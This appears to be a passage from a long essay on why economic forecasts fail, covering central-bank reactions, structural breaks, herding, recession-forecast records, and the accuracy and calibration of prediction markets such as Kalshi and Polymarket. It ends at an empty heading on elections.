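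Employment doesn't fit Sumner's argument well. Central banks care about it, yet forecasts of company payrolls kept their advantage over the naive forecast. Three months ahead, an equation based only on past payroll growth had 60 per cent of the naive forecast's squared error before 1985 and 31 per cent afterwards. Companies hire and dismiss people gradually, and policy may be too slow to offset changes already under way.

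A central bank that reacts reliably to public information should become more predictable, and there is some evidence of this. D'Agostino and colleagues found that an average of many small models could not beat the naive forecast of short-term interest rates before 1985, but could afterwards at horizons of one and three months. Investors also learned to judge economic news by the central bank's likely response. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Magic's Gone* describes how share prices regularly plunged on news of falling unemployment because analysts expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

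### Can a correct model forecast badly?

Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, tested a type of model that many central banks use, in which the economy's path follows from the decisions of households, firms and the central bank. Earlier studies had found that such models forecast at least as well as the Federal Reserve's staff, but Edge and Gürkaynak found that all of these forecasts were poor. Between 1992 and 2006, the model's forecasts of inflation from the next quarter onwards had an R-squared of about zero. The R-squared was at most 4 per cent for a statistical model and at most 8 per cent for the staff. A forecaster who knew only the period's average inflation would have done about as well as any of them.

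A model that forecasts inflation poorly may still be correct. If people expect high inflation, a determined central bank raises interest rates until they no longer do. When it succeeds, inflation departs from its target only because of surprises, which even a correct model can't forecast.

But a wrong model can fail in the same way. Suppose one economist believes that the pressure $x$ raises inflation and that policy offsets it, while another believes that inflation is a constant plus noise. When policy offsets all the pressure, both forecast the average every time and make identical errors, so forecasts from a period of successful policy can't show which economist is right. Their predictions would differ only if the central bank stopped responding. The first economist would then expect the variance of inflation to double, and the second would expect no change.

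Edge and Gürkaynak's defence applies only partly to the model they tested. In the simplest models of this kind, a central bank that stabilises inflation also keeps output at its natural level, a result economists call the "divine coincidence". In their model, wages as well as prices adjust slowly, so the bank can't stabilise everything at once. If it made inflation unpredictable, some movement in the gap between output and its natural level would probably still be predictable. This resembles Sumner's first exception, in which the central bank fights inflation and forecasters can predict the slump.

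### Better policy or smaller shocks?

A long period of steadier growth and inflation, known as the Great Moderation, also began in the mid-1980s, and some economists attribute it largely to luck. If only the foreseeable pressures had shrunk, to a fifth of their former size, R-squared in the example would have fallen from 50 to 4 per cent without any help from policy. But it would have stayed at 50 per cent if surprises had shrunk in the same proportion. Luck can therefore explain the experts' lost advantage only if it reduced the foreseeable part of inflation more than the rest.

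D'Agostino and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with a simulation. They fitted a model to each period and then combined the coefficients from one period, which describe how changes in one variable lead to changes in others, with the size of the shocks from the other. For consumer prices, the model's squared error relative to a naive forecast came out as follows:

| | Early shocks | Late shocks |
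|---|---|---|
| Early coefficients | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Late coefficients | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The new coefficients removed most of the model's advantage, while smaller shocks alone barely reduced it. The coefficients also seemed to explain the loss for industrial production, but not for producer prices. For producer prices, combining the late period's coefficients with the early period's shocks gave a relative error of 0.76, about the same as the early period's 0.78.

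This counts against luck as the main explanation, but it doesn't prove that policy was responsible. Coefficients also change when companies manage their inventories better or households find it easier to borrow. The San Francisco Fed (2002) listed changes in the labour force, productivity and monetary policy as possible reasons for the unstable Phillips curve. Stock and Watson called policy the obvious explanation, but warned that obvious explanations "are not always the right ones" and left the question open. Another reason for caution is that they estimated a much steadier inflation trend in the 1950s and 1960s than in the 1970s, so part of what changed in the 1980s was the end of an unusually turbulent period.

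The pattern of forecast failures also gives some support to the policy explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, Giannone, D'Agostino and Surico traced the loss of predictability in economic activity to the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. A central bank closely controls short-term rates, so what the spread indicates about the economy should change when policy does. A sharper test would be whether predictability returns when a central bank can't respond, for example because interest rates are already near zero. If luck were the whole explanation, this constraint on the central bank should make no difference.

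### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Forecasting equations can also fail because the public adapts to a new policy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), used this argument against estimating an equation from past data and then using it to choose between policies. The standard example is the Phillips curve. Suppose people expect inflation of 2 per cent, unemployment is normally 5 per cent, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Unemployment falls because wages agreed in advance fall behind prices, so companies hire more people.

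An economist who fits an equation to past data might conclude that 6 per cent inflation would keep unemployment at 3 per cent. But if the government aims for 6 per cent every year, workers come to expect it and ask for matching pay rises. Unemployment goes back to 5 per cent, while inflation stays at 6 per cent. The equation accurately described how people behaved when they expected 2 per cent inflation.

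Lucas called the forecasting success of the large economic models of his time unquestioned, but said it was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, ignored most data from before 1947 and adjusted the results when recent errors all went the same way. These habits improve forecasts for the next few quarters, even as the underlying relations change. Lucas suspected that part of this drift came from people revising their decisions as the economy around them changed. So a model can forecast well and still be a bad guide to policy, and Edge and Gürkaynak's argument shows that the reverse is also possible.

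Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. In the 1970s, for example, the Bank of England tried to slow the growth of money and credit with a scheme known as the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging for companies to borrow in ways that did not add to those deposits. Measured money grew more slowly, but it no longer showed how much credit companies were getting. When the scheme ended in 1980, some of that borrowing returned to the banks and measured money jumped.

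Indicators can fail for reasons other than Goodhart's law. In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the historical links between money, income and prices had "largely broken down", in a remark quoted by Jeffrey Fuhrer of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. American savers had been moving money out of bank deposits and into bond and share funds, which paid more. They would probably have done so even if the Federal Reserve had always ignored the money supply.

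### When a central bank steers by other people's forecasts

If private forecasters know things that a central bank doesn't, the bank could use their knowledge by raising interest rates whenever they expect inflation above target. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that if a central bank strictly targets such forecasts, whether published or implied by asset prices, there is usually no equilibrium in which people's expectations are consistent with how the economy behaves.

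A simplified example shows the difficulty. The target is 2 per cent, and only private forecasters can see the pressure $x$. The bank looks at their forecast $F$ and takes $b$ percentage points off inflation for every point by which $F$ exceeds the target. Forecasters know this, so they allow for it in advance, as in the fixed-point forecasts of attendance at a bar:

$$F - 2 = x - b\,(F - 2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F - 2 = \frac{x}{1+b}$$

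The more strongly the bank responds to the forecast, the less the forecast moves. If $b$ is 4 and the pressure is one percentage point, the bank removes 0.8 points of the pressure and the forecast is 2.2 per cent. If $b$ is 99, the bank removes 0.99 points and the forecast is 2.01 per cent.

When the movements are this small, slight errors in reading them can cause large policy mistakes. Suppose the bank's reading of the forecast is 0.1 points too high because of rounding or a poor sample, and the forecasters don't know it. The bank then pushes inflation down unnecessarily, by 0.4 points if $b$ is 4 and by 9.9 points if $b$ is 99. If the pressure is typically one point and the reading error 0.1 points, inflation is steadiest when $b$ is about 2.5, which removes only about 71 per cent of the pressure.

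A central bank that relies on inflation forecasts to set interest rates can't keep the forecast at exactly 2 per cent. The forecast would have to be 2 per cent whether the pressure on inflation was upwards or downwards, so the bank couldn't tell from it which way to move rates. But forecasters won't expect 2 per cent unless the bank moves rates correctly. Grossman and Stiglitz's market without noise has no equilibrium for a similar reason.

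Bernanke and Woodford also found that less strict rules based on forecasts are particularly likely to allow several equilibria, so that more than one set of expectations could prove correct. They concluded that private forecasts can contain useful information, but that a central bank needs its own explicit model of the economy. In a passage that Woolsey (2011) quotes, they suggested that the bank could show good faith by explaining how it makes its forecasts and, where necessary, commenting on private ones that disagree.

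Published forecasts also show when a central bank expects to miss its goals. In December 2011, Woolsey complained that the Federal Reserve was forecasting it would miss its own goals for an extended period. Short-term interest rates were then close to zero, which left the Fed fewer ways to respond. By Sumner's reasoning, a central bank that was able and willing to act would have changed its policy until it no longer expected to miss its goals.

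## How accurate are forecasts of recessions, growth and inflation?

Most recessions come as a surprise. One possible reason is that central banks offset the slumps they foresee, so the recessions that still happen are mostly ones they didn't foresee. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared the average forecast of private economists with the outcome in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted a year as a recession if the country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. They counted a recession as foreseen if the average forecast was for output to fall.

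| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Average error in recession years, percentage points | Growth forecasts followed by a recession, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | −5.9 | 11.4 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | −4.8 | 10.9 |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | −0.4 | 3.0 |

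In April of the year before the one being forecast, economists predicted growth in 1,293 cases, and a recession followed in 148 of them, or 11.4 per cent. Recessions occurred in 11.7 per cent of all years, so a growth forecast made that early offered almost no reassurance.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly, foreseeing only 6 of the 153 recessions by April of the year before they happened. The economist Andrew Brigden did a wider count of IMF forecasts that included very small countries. He found that the IMF predicted fewer than a quarter of recessions even in the spring of the year they happened (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

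American forecasters have been better at recognising recessions than at predicting them. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* examined the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The panel identified eight recessions and gave false alarms only in 1988 and 2022, but its forecasts usually came after the recession had started.

A growth forecast can miss a recession and still be good. Suppose economists correctly see a 70 per cent chance that output will grow by 3 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that it will shrink by 2 per cent. Their average forecast is growth of 1.5 per cent. In the years that turn out to be recessions, this forecast is 3.5 percentage points too high, so anyone who looks only at those years will think it badly biased.

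Probabilities are more informative than single growth forecasts. The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) expected growth of 1.9 per cent for the year, but also saw a 22.9 per cent chance that output would shrink in the fourth quarter.

### From this year to two years ahead

The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives typical errors for private and government forecasts released each summer from 2006 to 2025.

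| Typical error, percentage points | Same year | Next year | Year after next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

If future errors are like past ones, a forecast of 3 per cent growth this year means about a 70 per cent chance of growth between 1.3 and 4.7 per cent. That range runs from near-stagnation to a boom, even though half the year is already over when forecasters publish these numbers.

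Unemployment and interest rates are much easier to forecast for the current year than for later ones, because they usually start close to where they will end. Growth has no such starting point, and its forecast errors are nearly as large for this year as for next. From 2015 to 2024, American growth had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Someone who knew the average in advance and always predicted it would have done about as well as the forecasters, though their errors were measured over a different period.

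Forecasts improve quickly once a recession is close. BNP Paribas, a French bank, found that the Philadelphia panel's errors in recessions shrank as the forecast horizon shortened. But even one quarter ahead, the panel tended to underestimate how deep a recession would be.

### The inflation that forecasters missed

In early 2021, the Philadelphia panel expected American consumer prices to rise by 2.2 per cent over the next twelve months, but they rose by 7.3 per cent. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) compares the panel and several simpler methods with a neural network that estimates the underlying trend in inflation from 122 economic indicators. Montes-Galdón re-estimated the network every month, using only data up to that month. The results below are for twelve quarterly surveys.

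| Typical error in forecasts of inflation over the next year, percentage points | Rise, early 2021 to mid-2022 | Fall, mid-2022 to end of 2023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia panel | 4.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Neural network, more accurate version | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Equation using the last 12 months of inflation | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Same as the past year | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The panel did worse than every other method while inflation was rising and far better than all of them while it was falling. A belief that inflation would soon return to normal could explain both results, because that was a bad forecast in 2021 and a good one by late 2022.

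The network predicted the rise in inflation earlier than the panel did. In the third quarter of 2021 it forecast about 7 per cent for the next year, when the panel still expected 2.8 per cent and the outcome was 8.1 per cent. Over the whole period, however, it was no more accurate than an equation that used only past inflation. Montes-Galdón also designed the network after the episode and used the revised data of September 2026, two advantages that real forecasters did not have.

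Other forecasters also underestimated the rise in inflation. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that monthly inflation in 2021 averaged 6.93 per cent at an annual rate. Forecasts published during the year averaged 2.65 per cent from the Congressional Budget Office, 3.37 per cent from the Blue Chip survey of economists and 3.83 per cent from Federal Reserve policymakers.

These gaps exaggerate some of the misses, because forecasters were not all predicting the same measure. Consumer prices were on average 4.7 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2020, and Blue Chip's economists seem to have been forecasting this average. Their December forecast of 4.6 per cent was almost exactly right, but their January forecast of 2.0 per cent was too low on either measure.

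### The recession that did not come, and growth up to 2026

In December 2022 Federal Reserve policymakers expected growth of only 0.5 per cent in 2023, with unemployment rising to 4.6 per cent and inflation falling to 3.1 per cent. Many private economists predicted a recession. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), growth was 3.2 per cent, unemployment ended the year at 3.8 per cent and inflation at 2.8 per cent. The policymakers were nearly right about inflation, but they expected lowering it to involve weaker growth and higher unemployment than it did.

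An older forecast for 2023 had been much more accurate. The table below compares the policymakers' median forecasts from September 2020 (Federal Reserve, 2020) with later figures for actual outcomes.

| Output growth, per cent | Forecast in September 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| 2021 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 2022 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The forecast of 2023 growth made more than three years ahead was off by 0.7 percentage points, while the one made a few weeks before the year began was off by 2.7. Forecasters had learned a lot in between, including that inflation had surged and interest rates were rising fast, but they drew the wrong conclusion. The earlier forecast was close to the long-run average, which is often hard to improve on.

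Forecasters were too pessimistic about growth again in 2025. The Federal Reserve's policymakers lowered their forecast for that year from 1.7 per cent in March to 1.4 per cent in June. The Daily Upside's *Economists Are Increasingly Optimistic, Surveys Say* reports that economists polled by the *Wall Street Journal* raised theirs from 1 per cent in July to 1.9 per cent by October. The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) also raised its forecast for 2026, from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent.

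Forecasts can be far off even for the current quarter, as they were in the third quarter of 2026. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel expected growth at an annual rate of 2.5 per cent in that quarter, up from 2.2 per cent three months earlier. The day before the first official figure, the economist Jeremy Horpedahl combined several up-to-date estimates and got 3.24 per cent (EconoTimes' *Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%* (2026)). In late November the government put growth at 4.3 per cent. Because these are annual rates, the panel's error of 1.8 percentage points means that output grew less than half a percentage point more during the quarter than the panel had expected.

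Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that in December 2026 macroeconomists expected growth to continue. Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause. Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reports that in November the Philadelphia panel also saw a low probability of falling output. Judging by the international record, such forecasts have some value for the next few months but very little for 2028.

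### Did policy prevent the recessions that forecasters could foresee?

Central banks prevent some of the slumps that economists forecast, so their policies should produce false alarms as well as missed recessions. Of the 13 recessions that economists forecast in April of the year before, 8 didn't happen. This fits the policy explanation, but also fits plain uncertainty.

A sharper test is whether recessions are easier to foresee when interest rates are near zero. An and colleagues split their sample at 2008, after which many central banks had rates near zero. By October of the year before, economists had foreseen 1 of the 70 earlier recessions and 10 of the 83 later ones. They foresaw a larger share after 2008, but many of those recessions continued earlier ones, and another year of falling output is easier to forecast than the first. Greek output, for example, fell every year from 2008 to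 2013.

Policymakers' efforts to prevent predicted outcomes poorly explain the two recent American forecast misses. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by another percentage point between January and July 2023 instead of cutting them to prevent the predicted recession, although it also made emergency loans to banks in March. In 2021, policy made the inflation surprise worse. Stevanović cites an estimate by Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri that the Federal Reserve's easy policy added about 3 percentage points to peak inflation.

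### Structural breaks

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that forecasts fail badly mainly because of structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how the economy behaves. The most damaging kind is a shift in the level a variable tends to return to.

Suppose inflation tends to return to 2 per cent, and half of any gap closes each year. Something then changes, and inflation starts to move towards 6 per cent instead, but forecasters still use the old equation. If inflation is now $\pi$, the forecast for next year falls short of the true expectation by

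$$\big[6 + 0.5(\pi - 6)\big] - \big[2 + 0.5(\pi - 2)\big] = 2$$

The forecast is 2 points too low every year, however high inflation has risen. More data on the economy won't correct this error if the equation still pulls the forecast towards 2 per cent.

Forecasters can simply add last year's error to this year's forecast, which removes the 2 points. But last year's error also contained some noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, the correction lowers the average squared error from 5 to 2 after a break and raises it from 1 to 2 when there hasn't been one, so it helps on average only if the chance of a break is above 25 per cent. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* describes the same trade-off between bias and variance, and concludes that breaks are a bigger problem than limited information.

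Breaks should therefore cause large errors in the same direction for some time, and should affect sophisticated models as much as simple ones. The inflation of 2021 fits this well. Using data up to December 2020, Stevanović tested five machine-learning methods on about 128 economic series. Their average forecast for 2021 was 3.00 per cent, while a simple equation gave 3.52 per cent and actual inflation was 6.93 per cent. A model that allows for switches between high and low inflation gave 3.29 per cent, because the data did not yet show any sign of a switch.

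Stevanović then applied a version of the remedy using errors from 1978, when the simple equation would have underestimated inflation. Adding those errors to the equation's forecast for 2021 gave 6.83 per cent. Re-estimating the equation on data from 1973 to 1980 alone gave 6.19 per cent.

The figures 6.83 and 6.93 are close partly by luck, because the monthly errors happened to cancel over the year. The corrected forecast was less than half the actual figure for June and more than double it for August. The bigger difficulty is knowing in advance that the 1970s are the right comparison. Stevanović argues that the signs were visible in December 2020, including an index of supply-chain pressure far above normal. Much of the data behind that index was already public, but the New York Fed did not publish the index itself until January 2022.

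A version of the method that automatically chooses similar periods by oil price growth forecast overall inflation of 7.82 per cent. It forecast 2.21 per cent for inflation excluding food and energy, but the outcome was 5.34 per cent. Stevanović also applied the historical method to the 1979 surge, and the forecast was within half a point of actual inflation. That is encouraging, but testing the method on years when inflation surged can't show how often it would give a false alarm.

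Older Americans seem to have made a similar comparison. In February 2021 people over 60 expected inflation of 4 per cent over the next year, compared with 3 per cent among people under 40. But before 2020, when inflation was low, older people had also typically expected inflation about half a percentage point higher than younger people did.

A structural break could also explain why the recession predicted for 2023 didn't happen, since inflation had rarely fallen so far without a recession. But like Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, this explanation can be tested only if someone identifies the change early enough to improve a forecast.

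### Poor early data

Forecasters also have to estimate the current state of the economy before they can predict its future. If bad data were the main problem, all forecasters should make similar errors, and those errors should be largest where statistics are worst. An and colleagues found that the errors of private economists and the IMF had a correlation above 0.9. Economists also made larger errors when forecasting recessions in emerging economies than in advanced ones, although recessions in emerging economies were also deeper.

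Data revisions can account for a large part of a forecast's measured error. In September 2020 the Federal Reserve's policymakers expected output to fall by 3.7 per cent over the year. The government first estimated a fall of 2.5 per cent, then later revised it to 1.0 per cent. More than half of the final error of 2.7 points therefore came from revisions. But poor data can't explain why economists miss a recession that starts a year after their forecast, since even perfect data on the present would not show it.

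### Safety in numbers

Forecasters may lose clients if they alone are wrong, but they have an excuse if everyone else is wrong too. This gives them a reason to herd, or stay close to the consensus. If they herd, their forecasts should be closer to one another than to the outcome, and they should be slow to revise them.

Forecasts do cluster. In January 2021 the average of Blue Chip's ten highest inflation forecasts was only 0.8 percentage points above the average of its ten lowest, while the consensus forecast turned out to be 2.7 points too low. The Federal Reserve notes that its policymakers' projections differ from one another by much less than the typical past error. But forecasters who use the same data and similar models would agree closely even if none of them cared about reputation.

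Slow revision is easier to test because, by Samuelson's argument, one revision of a forecast should not predict the next. An and colleagues found that when private economists changed their growth forecast by one point between October and April, they typically moved it another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October.

Averaging can produce this pattern without any herding. If half of all economists react to bad news in spring and the rest in autumn, the average forecast falls twice, although each economist revises only once. The IMF's forecasts come from a single institution, so they are not averaged across forecasters, and their figure was lower, at 0.21. It was only 0.09 for advanced economies, so there is little sign of slow revision in the IMF's forecasts for them.

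Forecasters have no less trouble with booms than with recessions, which is evidence against a related theory that they avoid predicting recessions in particular because a false alarm harms them more than a correct warning helps them. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of such years, the average forecast was still about 1.5 points too low, whereas in recession years it had caught up by then. The widespread recession calls of 2022 are also hard to reconcile with a general fear of predicting recessions, although herding might explain why so many economists made the same call.

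### Shocks that nobody could foresee

Some shocks are impossible for any economic forecaster to predict. If these shocks fully explained forecast errors, the errors would be large, appear suddenly and go in either direction, and forecasters would revise their forecasts fully as soon as the news arrived.

Inflation in 2026 is a fairly clear example of how an unforeseen event can make a forecast wrong. According to Yardeni Research, Federal Reserve policymakers raised their inflation forecast for the year from 2.7 per cent in March to 3.6 per cent in June. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026) attributes a jump in inflation in March to energy prices, which surged after war began in the Middle East, an event that a better model of the American economy would not have predicted.

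Many recessions have no obvious trigger such as a currency or debt crisis. When An and colleagues excluded the recessions that followed these crises, they found that economists missed the rest in much the same way. They also found no clear sign that economists revised their forecasts slowly during recession years, which suggests that economists react quickly once a downturn is visible. However, that test is weak because it covers only 153 recessions.

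## How well do prediction markets forecast, and can their prices be beaten?

A prediction market is an exchange whose contracts pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens. Traders who misjudge inflation there lose money, whereas economists who misjudge it may lose some of their reputation. The best-known prediction markets are Kalshi, which opened in 2021 with a licence from an American regulator, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. People read a price of 30 cents on a dollar contract as a 30 per cent chance, because traders who thought the chance was higher would buy and push the price up.

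The prices of several contracts together can show how likely each range of outcomes is. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example from July 2025. A contract that would pay out if the Federal Reserve's interest rate was above 4 per cent in December cost 40 cents, and one for a rate above 4.25 per cent cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18 per cent chance of a rate above 4 but no higher than 4.25 per cent.

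### Why a price is not quite a probability

A contract has one price for buyers and another for sellers. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the offers on Kalshi on 7 May 2025 for a contract on whether American consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3 per cent in April. A bet on "yes" cost 32 cents and a bet on "no" cost 72. Buying both cost 104 cents and guaranteed a payout of one dollar. Buying "yes" made sense only for people who put the chance above 32 per cent, and buying "no" only for those who put it below 28, so people whose estimates fell in between had no reason to accept either offer.

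Fees widen this gap. Until April 2025, a trader who accepted someone else's offer at a price of $P$ dollars paid Kalshi $0.07P(1-P)$ per contract. At 50 cents the fee was 1.75 cents, more than a trader could expect to gain by correcting a one-point error in the price.

Contracts also tie up money until they settle. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within a year, the event has a 3 per cent chance of happening, the exchange pays no interest, and traders can earn 4 per cent elsewhere. Buying the contract is worthwhile only below 2.9 cents. Betting against the event pays 97 cents on average a year from now, which is worth 93.3 cents today, so the bet is worthwhile only if the contract costs more than 6.7 cents. A few optimists could therefore hold the price at 6 cents, twice the true probability, without giving anyone else a reason to bet against them.

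Risk can push a contract's price away from the event's probability if a dollar is worth more to people in some outcomes than in others. If people value a dollar 50 per cent more in a recession, and the chance of a recession is 20 per cent, a contract that pays a dollar in a recession should cost about 27 cents. Diercks and colleagues found slight evidence of this effect in Kalshi's prices, which somewhat overstated the odds of high inflation and high unemployment.

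Finally, because traders disagree, the price need not equal their average belief. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders bet everything they have, a price of 60 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 36 to 84 per cent. Under other assumptions about how much people bet, the price equals the average. Theory alone can't establish that a price is a good forecast, so researchers have to compare prices with outcomes.

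### Predictable events with unpredictable prices

A good prediction market makes events more predictable while its own price changes stay unpredictable. Suppose a candidate's contract trades at 50 cents before a debate, and the candidate is equally likely to perform well, which would raise the chance of winning to 80 per cent, or badly, which would lower it to 20. Samuelson's theorem implies that nobody can expect to profit by trading before the debate, but everyone can forecast the election much better after it.

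The Brier score measures the improvement. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. If the forecast is 80 per cent and correct, the expected score is

$$0.8 \times (1-0.8)^2 + 0.2 \times (0-0.8)^2 = 0.16$$

and a correct forecast of 20 per cent gives the same result. The score has improved by 0.09, which is exactly the square of the 30-cent price change. This holds generally. If $p_t$ is the price today and prices are a martingale that ends at 0 or 1, then

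$$E[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2] = E[p_t(1-p_t)] - E[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})]$$

The right side is the expected improvement in the Brier score, so a market's forecasts can improve only through price changes that nobody foresaw.

The formula also limits how much prices should move. If a contract trades at 50 cents, its squared price changes from then until settlement, measured in dollars, should add up to 0.25 on average, which allows for 25 moves of 10 cents. If prices typically moved 10 cents a day for 100 days, the total would be four times too large, and some of those moves would have to reverse predictably. Shiller's test of share prices rests on similar reasoning, but prediction markets are easier to test because their payoffs arrive sooner.

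### Good calibration can hide a useless forecast

The broadest recent study, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues in *PNAS*, examined about one million resolved contracts and questions from Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. These covered twelve subjects at horizons from hours to years. According to Tabarrok's summary, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were highly calibrated overall, meaning that events given a probability of *p* per cent happened about *p* per cent of the time.

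Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration is a poor standard for judging prediction markets. In most sports one team wins and the other loses, so a market that gave every team a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A market that gave one team in each game a 100 per cent chance of winning, and was wrong once in 100 games, would be slightly miscalibrated but far more useful, with a Brier score of 0.01.

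Forecasters can separate the two qualities by grouping forecasts that state the same probability:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of forecasts that gave probability $p_k$, $o_k$ is the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all $N$ events that happened. The first term is the calibration error. The second measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and the third measures how hard the questions were. Equal numbers of calibrated 80 and 20 per cent forecasts give 0 − 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.16. Always forecasting 50 per cent for the same events gives 0 − 0 + 0.25, or 0.25.

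Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. If, among events priced at 70 cents, political ones happened 80 per cent of the time and weather ones 60 per cent, the pooled record could look perfect. The *PNAS* study found systematic errors in some important areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that political prices were persistently too close to 50 per cent, while weather prices shortly before the event were too far from it.

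A single losing favourite is weak evidence that a prediction market is poorly calibrated, because well-calibrated favourites at 95 per cent should lose one time in 20. In August 2026, for example, Francesca Hong was the overwhelming favourite on Kalshi and Polymarket in Wisconsin's Democratic primary, but she lost, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*.

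### Interest rates and inflation

Researchers have to compare prediction market prices with other forecasts of the same events to judge whether the prices are informative. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus of economists on the day of each data release since 2022. For the Federal Reserve's interest rate, they compared Kalshi's forecasts with futures contracts, whose prices depend on the average rate over a month.

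| Average error, percentage points | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation excluding food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi forecast overall inflation better than economists did, though for the median the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. On the other two economic indicators, chance could easily explain the differences. Doing better on inflation is a modest achievement, because Kalshi's traders can read what economists say before they bet.

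The perfect record on interest rates is less impressive than it sounds, because the Federal Reserve usually moves rates in quarter-point steps, which lets a median forecast be exactly right. If traders see a 96 per cent chance of no change and a 4 per cent chance of a quarter-point cut, the median is exactly right when nothing changes, while the mean is off by 0.01 points. Futures prices give only a mean, and Kalshi's mean was no more accurate than theirs. Diercks and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders thought a half-point cut more likely than a quarter-point cut and were right.

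About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's forecast errors were similar to those of professionals surveyed by the New York Fed. Prediction markets therefore haven't overcome the difficulty of forecasting the economy months ahead. Their advantage is that they update continuously and give probabilities for many outcomes, including some, such as growth, that options markets don't cover.

### Tomorrow's temperature

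Weather is a cleaner test because each city provides a new result every day. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) covers 7,590 city-days in seven American cities from 2022 to August 2026. Each Kalshi contract covers a narrow range, such as 82 to 83°F. Crosier multiplied the midpoint of each range by its price and added the results to get the market's forecast.

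After the first hour of trading, on the day before the temperatures being forecast, the market's typical error was 2.44°F, compared with 2.70°F for the best public forecast, the National Weather Service's National Blend of Models. The market's error was still about 10 per cent smaller the next morning, at 1.88°F compared with 2.12°F. The market was more accurate in every city except Miami, where temperatures vary little, and its advantage was largest in the months when the public forecasts were least accurate.

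Traders can read all the public forecasts, so part of their advantage may come from combining them. Crosier tested this by calculating the best weighted average of six public forecasts, using only earlier days to set the weights. Against this average, the market's lead fell from 10 per cent to between 3 and 4 per cent, and on the final morning it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Anyone who combined the public forecasts well could therefore have gained most of the original lead. The remaining lead suggests that traders had something more, perhaps live readings or better models. Crosier cites a study by Patrick Brown, covering 24 locations on another exchange, that found much the same result.

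The temperature market also shows how predicting an event differs from predicting a price. When the National Blend changed by a typical 0.43°F, the market's forecast moved by only 0.016°F in the same direction. A trader who bought as soon as a warmer forecast came out would have gained almost nothing, even though the temperature was fairly predictable.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

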